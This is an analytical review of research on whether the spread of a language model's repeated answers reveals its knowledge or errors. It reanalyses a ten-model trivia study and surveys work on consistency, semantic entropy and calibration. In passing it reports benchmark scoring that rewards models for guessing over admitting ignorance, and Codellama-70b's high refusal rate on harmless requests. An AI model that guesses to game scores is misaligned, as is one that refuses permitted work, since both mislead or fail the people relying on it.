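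When nothing in the training text favours one wrong birthday over another, a model's wrong answers should scatter. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats this as the general pattern, in which a model that lacks the knowledge to support an answer gives arbitrary answers that contradict each other.

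The prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. If DeepSeek-V3 had replied "I don't know" three times, its answers would have had no spread, just as if it had known the date. Ignorance therefore produces spread only when models guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know".

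*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* provides evidence of how much errors scatter in more recent models. The researchers drew two answers to each of 4,326 factual questions and had the model withhold its answer if it judged the two inconsistent. The published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of questions for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. Right answers fell much less, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. The check had less effect on Claude Opus 4.5, cutting wrong answers from 30% to 20% and right ones from 37% to 34%. That model already left about a third of the questions unanswered, so its remaining errors may have been mostly ones it made consistently.

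Some wrong answers vary little across repeated trials. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, though the right answer is 1. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model being poorly suited to the task, since it processes chunks such as "SEE" and not single letters. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, including common misconceptions, and repetition in that text makes the wrong answer more likely. *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a fact an "unconfident unknown" if the model gives varying wrong answers, such as Mars, Venus, Jupiter, Saturn and Neptune, and a "confident unknown" if it gives the same wrong answer every time. Identifying a confident unknown requires an answer key, because without one it looks the same as a fact the model knows perfectly.

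### What agreement reveals about accuracy

A short formula shows how much depends on whether errors scatter. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and any two correct answers count as the same. Let c be the error collision, the probability that two independently drawn wrong answers are the same. Two answers can match because both are right, which happens with probability p², or because both are wrong and coincide, which happens with probability (1 − p)²c. The probability of a match is therefore

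A = p² + (1 − p)²c

If wrong answers never coincide, c is 0 and p is the square root of A, so accuracy can be calculated exactly from agreement. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so c is always 1. Then p = 0.9 and p = 0.1 both give A = 0.82, and agreement can't distinguish a model that is nearly always right from one that is nearly always wrong. A question with four options has three wrong answers, so c is at least 1/3. For a birthday, c can be as low as 1/364.

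| Probability of a correct answer (p) | A when c = 0 | A when c = 1/3 | A when c = 0.77 | A when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

An open question can be almost as bad as a yes-or-no question if one wrong answer is much more common than the others. With c = 0.77, a model that is right 20% of the time has an agreement of about 0.53, and one that is right 70% of the time has an agreement of about 0.56. A few dozen samples are too few to tell these models apart reliably.

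For a fixed c, agreement falls as accuracy p increases to c/(1 + c), and rises after that. With c = 0.77 the turning point is about 0.44, so a model that improves from 10% to 40% accuracy becomes less consistent. Agreement determines accuracy uniquely only when p is above 2c/(1 + c), which is 0.87 for this c. With c = 0.1 that threshold is 0.18, which most models would exceed on most topics.

Ranking two models by agreement doesn't require knowing c, but c has to be similar for both. A model with p = 0.5 and c = 0.8 has an agreement of 0.45, while one with p = 0.6 and c = 0.1 has 0.38, so the less accurate model would rank higher. This could happen if the first model had absorbed a popular misconception and the second was guessing at random when wrong.

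If a model is calibrated, the spread of its answers can show its average accuracy but not which answers are wrong. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer 90% of the time on each of a hundred yes-or-no questions. That answer will be right on about 90 of the questions and wrong on about 10, but agreement can't show which 10. Calibration is an assumption about errors, since it limits how often a model can be consistently wrong. Without some such assumption, spread measures only how consistent a model is, not how accurate.

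### The expert and the novice

The formula applies only to factual questions, since p has no meaning for Simione's opinion prompt. The argument depends on its fourth premise to connect the two kinds of question, and that premise is its weakest part.

Suppose a volcanologist with wide interests and a novice who has seen one documentary each name their favourite thing about volcanoes on a hundred separate days. The volcanologist names 25 subjects four times each, and the novice says "lava" every time. If the 25 subjects are unrelated in meaning, the volcanologist has a response dispersion of 24 and the novice has 1, so Simione's rule would select the novice to take a quiz on volcanoes. A volcanologist who named the same crater every time would also score 1. In these cases dispersion reflects a person's tastes, and knowing more gives a person more to choose from.

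The evidence about training text doesn't explain why spread should fall with knowledge when the questions ask for favourites. Nearly all documents that give the year Vesuvius buried Pompeii give AD 79, so training on more of them should concentrate a model's probability on that year. Documents about volcanoes don't converge like this on a favourite subject. A base model that predicted its training text perfectly would name favourites as varied as those of the people who wrote it, and this variety has no obvious connection with how many volcano questions the model could answer.

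The best reply is that people are a poor guide to models. Better training may give a model sharper probabilities on opinions as well as facts, so that spread on any prompt shows how well developed the model is. There is some reason to expect this on factual questions, because a calibrated model that becomes more accurate must also become more consistent on average. For opinions it is a reasonable conjecture, and some of Simione's results fit it. With OpenAI's embeddings, Codellama-70b had a count between 81 and 85 on all twelve topics, while GPT-4's count was between 3 and 11. Codellama-70b was the least accurate model on every topic, and GPT-4 was always among the top three.

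But if sharpness is a general property of a model, its spread on the volcano prompt indicates overall quality, not knowledge about volcanoes. A prompt about music should then predict scores on the volcano quiz just as well, and the method could not find a model that is mediocre in general but unusually good on volcanoes. Someone choosing a model for a narrow subject would learn little beyond what a published ranking of general ability already shows.

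Mixtral-8x7b, one of the ten models, fits neither interpretation. Its count ranged from 2 on music to 82 on television, far too wide a range for a fixed property of the model. Music was also its worst topic, with 60% of answers correct, while it got 82% right on television, which had only 17 questions.

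## The 2024 test on ten models and twelve trivia topics

Simione's own experiment appears to be the only direct test of whether opinion prompts can rank models by what they know about a topic. It ranked ten models twice on each of twelve topics, once by accuracy on a trivia quiz and once by response dispersion, and compared the rankings. The published results favour the method, but the same tables suggest that it mostly distinguished very strong models from weaker ones and detected little or no topic-specific knowledge.

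### The quiz and the models

The questions come from IRC Wiki, a public collection written for trivia games in online chat rooms. Simione started with 1,671 questions and dropped those on anime, video games, religion and mythology. He merged film quotations into the film topic and three kinds of music question (name the artist, name the film, finish the lyrics) into the music topic. He also removed every question with more than one accepted answer, and called the result IRC-WikiTriviaQA.

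His text and table disagree slightly about the size of the dataset. The text gives 11 topics and 1,397 questions, but the table lists 12 topics, and its question counts, which run from 14 for sport to 287 for music, add up to 1,374. The accuracy scores show that 1,397 is right. GPT-3.5 scored 85.7% on animals, which is impossible with the 136 questions listed but matches 120 out of 140. The scores for food, films, music and science also fit slightly higher counts than the table gives (228, 223, 291 and 56). With these five corrections, the table adds up to 1,397.

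The ten models varied widely in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus were the most capable, followed by GPT-3.5. Google's Gemini-Pro and several open models came next: Llama2-70b, Mixtral-8x7b, Yi-34b and two versions of the small Mistral-7b. The tenth was Codellama-70b, which Meta built for programming. The paper also lists two Llama 3 models and a larger Mixtral but gives no results for them.

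Each model answered each question once, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Its grades differed from Simione's hand grades on about one answer in sixty, which matters little when models' scores are far apart but could easily change the order of models with close scores. On geography, for example, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 came top with 72, 71 and 70 right answers out of 77. GPT-4 also graded its own answers, and a slight bias towards one model would not show up in an overall agreement rate.

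### The published results

Simione reports the results in two ways, one of which is the Spearman correlation between dispersion and accuracy across the ten models. This correlation should be negative if the method works. With OpenAI's embeddings, it averages −0.59 and ranges from −0.81 on sport to −0.10 on music.

The other simulates a user choosing between two models. Ten models make 45 pairs, so the twelve topics give 540 comparisons. In each comparison the user picks the model with the lower dispersion, and the choice succeeds if that model scored higher on the quiz. Simione adds a tolerance, because a user who is spared writing a quiz may accept a slightly worse model. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the choice also succeeds if the chosen model scored less than 10 points below the other.

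| Method of choosing | No tolerance | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower dispersion, OpenAI embeddings | 73.5% | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Lower dispersion, edit similarity | 71.5% | 80.4% | 87.2% |
| Random choice | 50.9% | 59.5% | 67.5% |

Random choice already succeeds two-thirds of the time at that tolerance, so the 88.5% is less impressive than it looks. The method still beats random choice by about 21 to 23 points in every column.

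The evidence for individual topics is weaker, because a correlation across only ten models has to be large to be unlikely by chance. According to a table from the University of Washington, a correlation across ten items must reach 0.648 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Sport, football, science and history pass this threshold, while computers and cartoons, both at −0.64, fall just short.

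The strongest correlation, for sport, is also the least reliable, because the sport quiz had only 14 questions and each one changes a model's score by seven percentage points. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, are generally much too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Only three of the twelve topics have more than 200. For GPT-4's 13 right answers out of 14, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from 79% to 106%, although a score can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, runs from 69% to 99%.

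### The effect of Codellama-70b

Simione's paper lists every model's accuracy and dispersion on every topic. The calculations below are not in the paper but use its figures, with OpenAI's embeddings unless stated otherwise. Counting pairs with equal accuracy as successes and pairs with equal dispersion as failures reproduces his 73.5% exactly (397 of 540), and the other pair counts follow the same rule.

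Codellama-70b had the lowest accuracy and the highest dispersion on all twelve topics. It got between 2% and 24% of the questions right, while the next-worst model on each topic got between 36% and 81%. On food, it answered about 4 of 228 questions correctly. It probably didn't score this low from lack of knowledge, since Meta made it by training a Llama 2 model further on code, and Llama2-70b got 71.5% of the same food questions right.

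More likely, Codellama-70b often failed to answer at all. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a set of security tests for language models, found that the model refused 70% of a set of harmless requests that sounded suspicious, while several other models refused fewer than 15%. Those requests were about computer security, so the finding shows a general tendency to refuse but is not direct evidence about trivia. The prompt format is another possible cause. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the 70-billion-parameter version needs a different template from the smaller versions, and a service that used the wrong one could have received poor answers to every question.

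Either problem could also explain the high dispersion. A model that replies with a paragraph of objections when asked for one word will seldom write the same paragraph twice. In that case the method correctly identified a model that was useless for trivia, but a user would have noticed this after reading two or three replies.

Codellama-70b strongly affects the averages because it ranks last on both measures every time. The table shows the correlation for each topic with and without it.

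| Topic | Questions | All ten models | Without Codellama-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 14 | −0.81 | −0.73 |
| Football | 169 | −0.79 | −0.72 |
| Science | 56 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| History | 84 | −0.69 | −0.57 |
| Computers | 29 | −0.64 | −0.50 |
| Cartoons | 69 | −0.64 | −0.50 |
| Animals | 140 | −0.59 | −0.43 |
| Television | 17 | −0.57 | −0.41 |
| Films | 223 | −0.55 | −0.37 |
| Food | 228 | −0.54 | −0.37 |
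| Geography | 77 | −0.49 | −0.29 |
| Music | 291 | −0.10 | +0.24 |

The average correlation weakens from −0.59 to −0.44. On music, the topic with the most questions, the more dispersed models now tend to be better. The threshold for nine models is 0.700, and only sport and football pass it. The less dispersed model is now the better one in 67% of pairs. With a tolerance of 10 points, this rises to 86%, compared with roughly 73% for random choice.

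The twelve topics are also not independent tests, because the same models are used in each and rank in much the same order. A simpler check is to average each model's accuracy and dispersion over all the topics and compute a single correlation. The correlation is −0.68 for the ten models, just past the threshold, but without Codellama-70b it is −0.57 and falls short. The data are consistent with a real link between dispersion and general ability, but nine models are too few to establish one.

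### Which pairs the method gets right

The successes were very unevenly distributed. Three models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5, took the top three places on almost every topic. Six others, from Gemini-Pro down to the two versions of Mistral-7b, formed a middle group.

| Pair | Comparisons | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Codellama-70b and any other model | 108 | 100% |
| One of the top three and one of the middle six | 216 | 89% |
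| Two of the top three | 36 | 75% |
| Two of the middle six | 180 | 39% |
| All pairs | 540 | 73.5% |

The method did worse than chance within the middle group. The two models differed in accuracy in 167 of those 180 comparisons. The model with less dispersed answers was more accurate in 57 of the 167 and less accurate in 107, and the dispersions were equal in the other three.

Much of this comes from Yi-34b and the two versions of Mistral-7b. Yi-34b's dispersion was between 58 and 72, while neither version of Mistral-7b went above 42. But Yi-34b was more accurate than both on all twelve topics, by about 13 points on average, so a user who followed the rule would have picked the worse model in all 24 of these comparisons.

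Looking only at models of similar ability weakens almost any correlation, so some drop is unsurprising. Six models are also too few to show that low dispersion generally goes with lower accuracy in the middle of the range. Different temperatures for the opinion prompts could even have caused the pattern. But users most need help comparing models of similar ability, since few people in 2024 would have needed a new method to choose GPT-4 over Mistral-7b.

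### A fixed ranking as the baseline

Random choice is a weak baseline because a model that does well on one topic usually does well on others. If a user ranks the ten models by their accuracy on the animal questions and uses that ranking for the other eleven topics, the user picks the better model, or one that ties, in 464 of 495 pairs (94%). Choosing by dispersion on the same eleven topics succeeds in 364 pairs (74%). Among the middle six models, the ranking succeeds in 85% of pairs and dispersion in 40%.

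Much larger collections of scores show the same tendency. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 4,272 models to multiple-choice questions in 56 subjects, from abstract algebra to marketing. Across all pairs of subjects, the median correlation between the models' scores was 0.916. About 98% of the models were community-made variants, most built from a small set of closely related originals, so the correlation may be different among leading commercial models.

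The research group Epoch AI compared whole benchmarks instead, including tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It cautions that models released years apart will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark, which raises such correlations. Simione's ten models also differ widely in ability, so a similar caution applies.

The comparison with a fixed order is slightly unfair because ranking models by their animal scores requires an answer key, while measuring dispersion does not. But users can usually look up a published ranking. Dispersion would be more useful for a new model with no published scores, or for a topic on which the usual order of models changes.

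The printed figures allow a rough test of whether dispersion reflects changes in which model does better from one topic to another. In 31 of the 495 pairs, the model that did better on animals did worse on the other topic. On food, for instance, Mixtral-8x7b overtook both Gemini-Pro and Yi-34b. Ranking by dispersion put the better model on the other topic first in 15 of the 31 pairs and the worse one first in 16, about what guessing would give. Several of these reversals have a margin of only one or two questions and may be luck, so the test could miss a modest ability to detect topic knowledge.

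A stronger check is to try predicting scores on one topic from the dispersion of answers on another. If dispersion reflects what a model knows about music, dispersion on the music prompt should predict music scores better than dispersion on the football prompt does. If it reflects only the model's general quality, the topic of the prompt should not matter.

| Dispersion taken from | Comparisons | Success |
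|---|---|---|
| The same topic as the quiz | 540 | 73.5% |
| A different topic | 5,940 | 73.9% |

The second row matches each topic's dispersion with every other topic's quiz. On average, prompts about a different topic worked as well as prompts about the quiz's own topic. The football prompt did especially well, predicting 79% of the pairs on the other eleven topics, compared with 73% for those topics' own prompts. For these ten models, response dispersion worked as a rough indicator of overall quality, and naming the topic in the prompt did not measurably improve the predictions.

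### One model across twelve topics

The same data can show whether a model's dispersion is lower on the topics it knows better. Simione did not propose using the method to compare topics within a model, but he did suggest that low dispersion reflects knowledge of a topic. This comparison tests that idea without differences between models affecting the result. The table gives each model's Spearman correlation between dispersion and accuracy across the twelve topics.

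| Model | Dispersion | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2–15 | 84–99% | −0.52 |
| Gemini-Pro | 18–29 | 59–95% | −0.40 |
| Codellama-70b | 81–85 | 2–24% | −0.26 |
| Mistral-7b v0.1 | 7–42 | 36–81% | −0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6–18 | 79–98% | +0.04 |
| Mistral-7b v0.2 | 5–26 | 36–81% | +0.06 |
| Llama2-70b | 12–54 | 57–91% | +0.07 |
| Yi-34b | 58–72 | 67–87% | +0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 3–11 | 83–100% | +0.18 |
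| Mixtral-8x7b | 2–82 | 60–86% | +0.42 |

The ten correlations average −0.04. None is significant, since the threshold for twelve topics is 0.591. Claude 3 Opus comes closest to the predicted pattern, but with ten models, a correlation of about that size is not surprising.

This result doesn't rule out a link. The quizzes were not equally hard, so comparing a model's accuracy on two of them is a poor way to tell which topic it knows better. Most models did well on football and badly on music, but this may only mean that the music questions, many of them about lyrics, were harder. The number of natural answers to the opinion prompt also varies by topic. The sport and television quizzes had fewer than 20 questions each, which adds noise to every correlation in the table.

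Mixtral-8x7b's dispersion varied widely across topics without a matching change in accuracy. It was 12 or less on seven topics, 26 on geography, and 68 or more on the other four. The model answered an average of 74% of the questions correctly on the seven low-dispersion topics and 80% on the other five, so something other than knowledge must have caused the difference in dispersion. The model may have followed the one-word instruction on some topics and written sentences on others. The quiz scores wouldn't show this, because the grader accepted any response that contained the right answer.

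The jump greatly changed Mixtral-8x7b's ranking. On music, it had the lowest dispersion of the ten models but ranked seventh in accuracy. On television, it had the second-highest dispersion but tied for third in accuracy. Users of the method should therefore read a sample of the answers before trusting the dispersion score, and discard any model that ignored the instruction.

### Identical correlations for two embeddings

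Simione's tables also seem to contain a copying error. For every topic, they list the same correlation with accuracy for OpenAI's embeddings and for edit similarity, even though the two methods usually rank the models slightly differently. On music, both are listed as −0.10, but recalculating from the printed figures gives −0.10 for OpenAI's embeddings and −0.01 for edit similarity. On food, both are listed as −0.54, but the recalculated correlation for edit similarity is −0.44.

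The printed values match OpenAI's embeddings in each case, so the edit similarity figures are probably the wrong ones. Edit similarity's average correlation over the twelve topics is about −0.56, compared with −0.59 for OpenAI's embeddings, so the mistake has little effect on Simione's conclusion that the free local method works nearly as well as the commercial one.

### Limits and untested uses

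The main shortcoming Simione acknowledges is the lack of other suitable data. One of the few question sets sorted by topic, part of a collection called Quasar, has only 132 questions across nine topics. He suggests further tests on specialised sets, such as a collection of medical questions. He left some topics out of his own test so that niche subjects would not weigh too heavily on the averages, but he says they would be useful in a larger study.

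All twelve topics were general knowledge, which makes the test less relevant to the narrow subjects where the method would be most useful. A better test would use specialist subjects and include models trained for them, such as a medical model that beats a stronger general model on medicine but loses to it elsewhere. A fixed ranking of the models would fail on such a test, so the results could show whether dispersion measures more than overall quality.

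Simione also proposes two uses for tracking dispersion in one model over time. During fine-tuning, which is further training for a specific task, a fall in dispersion would suggest that the model is learning the subject. A rise in dispersion on a topic the model used to know would be a warning sign of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old knowledge as it learns new material. He presents the second use as a belief he would like to see validated, and the paper tests neither.

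Tracking one model on one topic during fine-tuning would avoid some of the problems above, since the prompt and the quiz would stay the same. But fine-tuning can change how a model answers as well as what it knows. A model trained to give short, uniform replies could show a sharp fall in dispersion without learning any facts. A test would need to measure accuracy at several points during training and check that dispersion falls as accuracy rises.

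As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication, and Simione does not appear to have released a revised version. An exact repeat is now harder because Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus, one of the two strongest models in the test, on 5 January 2026 (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). A new study could use current models with the same quiz and opinion prompt, which are both public. It would need to report the temperature of the opinion prompts, include several models of similar ability, and compare dispersion with a published ranking as well as with random choice.

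## Spread as a sign that a single answer is wrong

When a factual question has one right answer and a model gives several different answers, at least some of them must be wrong. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the answers are right, because a model can repeat a mistake. Spread can therefore reveal errors only to the extent that a model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones. In most experiments they do, but how much more depends heavily on the model and the questions.

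### Three forms of the consistency hypothesis

Xiao and colleagues call this assumption the "consistency hypothesis" and state it in three forms. Each concerns the sampled answers to one question:

- Sim-Correct: a correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than an incorrect answer is.
- Sim-Separate: correct answers are more similar to each other than incorrect answers are to each other.
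- Sim-Any: a correct answer is more similar to the other answers, right or wrong, than an incorrect answer is.

Only Sim-Any can be used without labels, since the other two require knowing which answers are correct. Its confidence score for an answer is that answer's average similarity to all the other samples. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times, answering "Canberra" seven times and "Sydney" three times. If identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers 0, each "Canberra" matches six of the nine other answers and scores 0.67, while each "Sydney" matches two and scores 0.22. If the model had instead answered "Sydney" seven times, the wrong answer would have scored 0.67.

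Xiao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on eight datasets for answering questions, summarizing news articles and turning requests into database queries. They drew 30 answers to each item and measured similarity mainly by the share of words two answers had in common. All three forms of the hypothesis held on average on every dataset, with the largest gap for Sim-Correct.

An average over a dataset can hide many exceptions, so Xiao and colleagues also checked how well the Sim-Any score separated individual right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.80 on TriviaQA, 0.82 to 0.85 on questions about a supplied passage, and 0.74 to 0.76 on database queries. Scoring answers by the average probability of their tokens did worse on all three (0.74, 0.75 and 0.62).

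These scores may be somewhat inflated. The 30 answers came from six temperatures between 0.25 and 1.5, and an answer drawn at 1.5 is more likely to be both unusual and wrong than one drawn at 0.25. Part of the separation may therefore reflect temperature. Xiao and colleagues did find stronger support for the hypothesis when they mixed temperatures. Support was weaker for a model fine-tuned on database queries than for a different model without that training, perhaps because fine-tuning makes errors less varied.

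### Any disagreement as a warning

A simpler rule is to distrust any answer that changes between attempts. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered each of 130 prompts five times at a temperature of 0.7. The prompts were 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a test covering 57 subjects) and 30 instructions with a constraint that a program could check, such as writing a sentence about the weather without digits.

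The most common of the five answers was wrong in 40 of 421 cases (9.5%) when all five agreed, and in 61 of 99 (61.6%) when there was any disagreement. The published accuracy figures imply that even when four of the five agreed, the majority answer was wrong slightly more than half the time.

The rule still missed 40 of the 101 errors, because in those cases the model gave the same wrong answer five times. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o made few errors, so its 95% interval is wide (0.51 to 0.77) and barely excludes 0.5, the value expected from chance.

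The results also differed by task, with an AUROC of 0.96 on constraints, 0.68 on mathematics and 0.66 on MMLU. The constraint figure is not really label-free, because a program graded whether each output met the constraint and the researchers computed the spread from those grades. The MMLU figure, which is the most relevant to factual knowledge, is modest.

Disagreement between runs also helps predict errors when a model works as an agent, taking several steps such as searches before it answers. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions and counted the different sequences of steps. Accuracy was 82–87% on questions with at most two sequences and 41–65% on those with four or more. Measures of this variation detected failures with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points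 over a single run, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered.

### What grouping by meaning adds

Semantic entropy should detect errors better than plain entropy when a model expresses one answer in several ways. Arana and colleagues compared the two and found almost no difference, with semantic entropy scoring between 0.61 and 0.80. But their test could hardly have shown a difference, because for answers that were numbers, option letters or the outcome of a check, they grouped identical answers together, which is nearly the same as not grouping by meaning.

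Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) provide better evidence in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. They also used trivia and science questions with free-form answers, and their results did not change significantly when they compared the text of the answers instead of the meaning. For short factual answers, most of the signal therefore seems to come from whether the answers differ at all.

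Grouping answers by meaning can't help when a model keeps repeating one wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues that evaluated these errors separately. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting errors that varied between samples and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for detecting repeated errors.

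### Agreement on hard questions

A rule that works when a model is usually right can fail on harder questions. In Ding's audit, the correlation between agreement and correctness was only 0.20 to 0.59. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data and found an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85.

The table shows what this means for someone who trusts an answer only if at least 80% of the samples agree. It covers GPQA, the graduate-level multiple-choice test, and each result is one student's 50 answers to one question. The last column follows approximately from the other three and is not in Ding's paper.

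| Model | Results with agreement of at least 0.8 | Accuracy, all results | Accuracy at 0.8 or above | Accuracy below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 50% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 62% | 52% | 64% | 32% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 58% | 72% | 38% |
| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% | 35% |

The rule was least useful for gpt-4.1, the most consistent model. The model's agreement reached 0.8 in 77% of results, and 48% of those were wrong. Discarding the other results would have raised accuracy by only four percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning made gpt-4.1-mini more accurate and its high agreement more trustworthy.

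Ding found a similar pattern in a small check on Anthropic's models that used ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement, reaching 0.8 on 88% of the questions, but 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong, and the correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.74.

Drawing more samples would not have exposed many of gpt-4.1's errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, the model was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question, even though the students wrote their own prompts. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) argues that when nothing outside the model can check an answer, more samples only reinforce shared misconceptions.

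Lucky guesses explain part of the weak signal on multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses may happen to pick the right option, and nothing in its answers would distinguish that guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi derives a ceiling on the AUROC from this. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of guessing correctly. If the model knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, then K = (a − c)/(1 − c), and no signal can do better than

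K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

The first term covers correct answers that the model knew, which a perfect signal always ranks above wrong answers. The second covers lucky guesses, which the signal ranks above wrong answers only half the time. With four options and gpt-4.1's accuracy of 48%, K is 0.31 and the ceiling is 0.82. For open questions, c is close to zero, so the ceiling is close to 1.

Althoubi's own tests used eight answers per question from open models. On GPQA, the AUROC for the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 was only 0.61, with a ceiling of 0.74. But on open-ended mathematics problems, the AUROC for two Qwen3 models was between 0.92 and 0.96.

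Those Qwen models have a switch that turns reasoning on or off, so Althoubi could test its effect without changing the model. Agreement was a slightly better signal with reasoning off. On four other benchmarks, turning reasoning off raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.87 for the smaller model and from 0.83 to 0.89 for the larger one. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match. This matters for newer models that always reason before answering, although Althoubi found no clear disadvantage for reasoning models when comparing different models.

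### Shuffling the options

High agreement on a multiple-choice question can also come from an option's position in the list. To test this, Ding gave gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders, drawing 50 answers each time. A model that recognized the right answer should have picked it wherever it appeared.

The most common answer had the same content in every order of the options for only 56% of the questions with gpt-4.1 and 35% with gpt-4.1-mini. Both models also chose "D" about 15% of the time, whichever option was listed there, compared with 25% for an even split. Repeating a question with the options in a fixed order hides this problem, because position has the same influence on every sample. Shuffling the options before each repeat would make the effect of position show up as disagreement between the answers.

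Accuracy fell too, from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1. This is weaker evidence. The correct answers were evenly spread over the four letters in the original order, so a bias against "D" would not explain the drop, and with 48 questions some of it may be chance.

### Limits of Ding's data

The figure of 48% wrong at high agreement is approximate. Nobody recorded which version of each model the students used, and the students may have shared code. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, which would make some correct answers count as confident errors. In a later run with recorded versions, Ding again found higher agreement for gpt-4.1, but the run was too small to confirm that agreement was a less reliable sign of correctness for that model.

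Zhang and colleagues also note that the students' files don't record the temperature. The assignment called for 1.0, but nobody can check whether every student used it. They simulated how much agreement on wrong answers would arise if a model drew independently from fixed preferences on each question. In their controlled runs of five open models, the simulation reproduced practically all of the observed agreement. In Ding's AIME data it reproduced only 59–78%, and they could not tell whether the difference came from the models or from the students' varied setups.

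### How often a frequent answer is right

An AUROC shows whether answers with more agreement are more often right, but not how often they are right. A user can infer that rate from the agreement only if the model is calibrated.

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether answers a model gives more often are more likely to be correct. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They had models answer the same question 100 times at a temperature of 1, then plotted the accuracy of the most frequent answer to each question against its frequency. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the two were roughly equal. GPT-4o and o1-preview were better calibrated than their smaller versions.

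Two features of the test bias the results in opposite directions. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. This removed many questions that the models reliably get right, so frequent answers look less trustworthy than they would on ordinary questions. But the researchers grouped answers by matching their text, so two wordings of one answer could count as different and make its measured frequency too low.

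In 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated, including on SimpleQA, where a language model grouped the answers by meaning. Many models with further training were overconfident, meaning their most common answer was right less often than its frequency suggested. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, whereas OpenAI found that its larger chatbots were better calibrated than its smaller ones.

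A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7b suggests that calibration depends on the type of training. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on which of two answers people prefer. Most chatbots have had this kind of training, or training with rewards, so a user shouldn't read the frequency of an answer as its probability of being right.

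### Pooling agreement over many questions

Zollo and colleagues tested agreement more widely, on nine open reasoning models and five sets of questions. Three of the models did not answer the free-form questions in a usable format, which left 36 combinations of model and question set. With 100 repeated answers per question, agreement had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for token probabilities and 0.64 for the models' stated confidence. Ding compared similar signals on 50 GPQA questions, and agreement again performed best, but the sample was too small to show that the difference was real.

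Calibration was worse for factual knowledge than for mathematics. The average gap between agreement and accuracy was 3.7 percentage points on mathematics and 14.4 points on trivia and science questions.

Drawing 100 answers per question takes a lot of compute, so Zollo and colleagues developed a method that needs as few as two. They draw two answers to each of several hundred questions and record 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. A single 0 or 1 is a poor estimate of how often answers to that question agree, but the average over a group of questions estimates the group's average agreement. They then train a small statistical model to predict from one answer whether a second would match it. They adjust these predictions on a separate set of pairs, so that answers with a predicted agreement of 70% match a second answer about 70% of the time. After that, a user needs only one answer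 to a new question to get a confidence score.

With two answers per training question, the method had an AUROC of 0.69 and an average calibration error of 8.3 percentage points. The same procedure trained on an answer key reached 0.73 and 5.1 points. The remaining gap has a limit that more unlabelled data can't remove. Among answers with the same confidence score,

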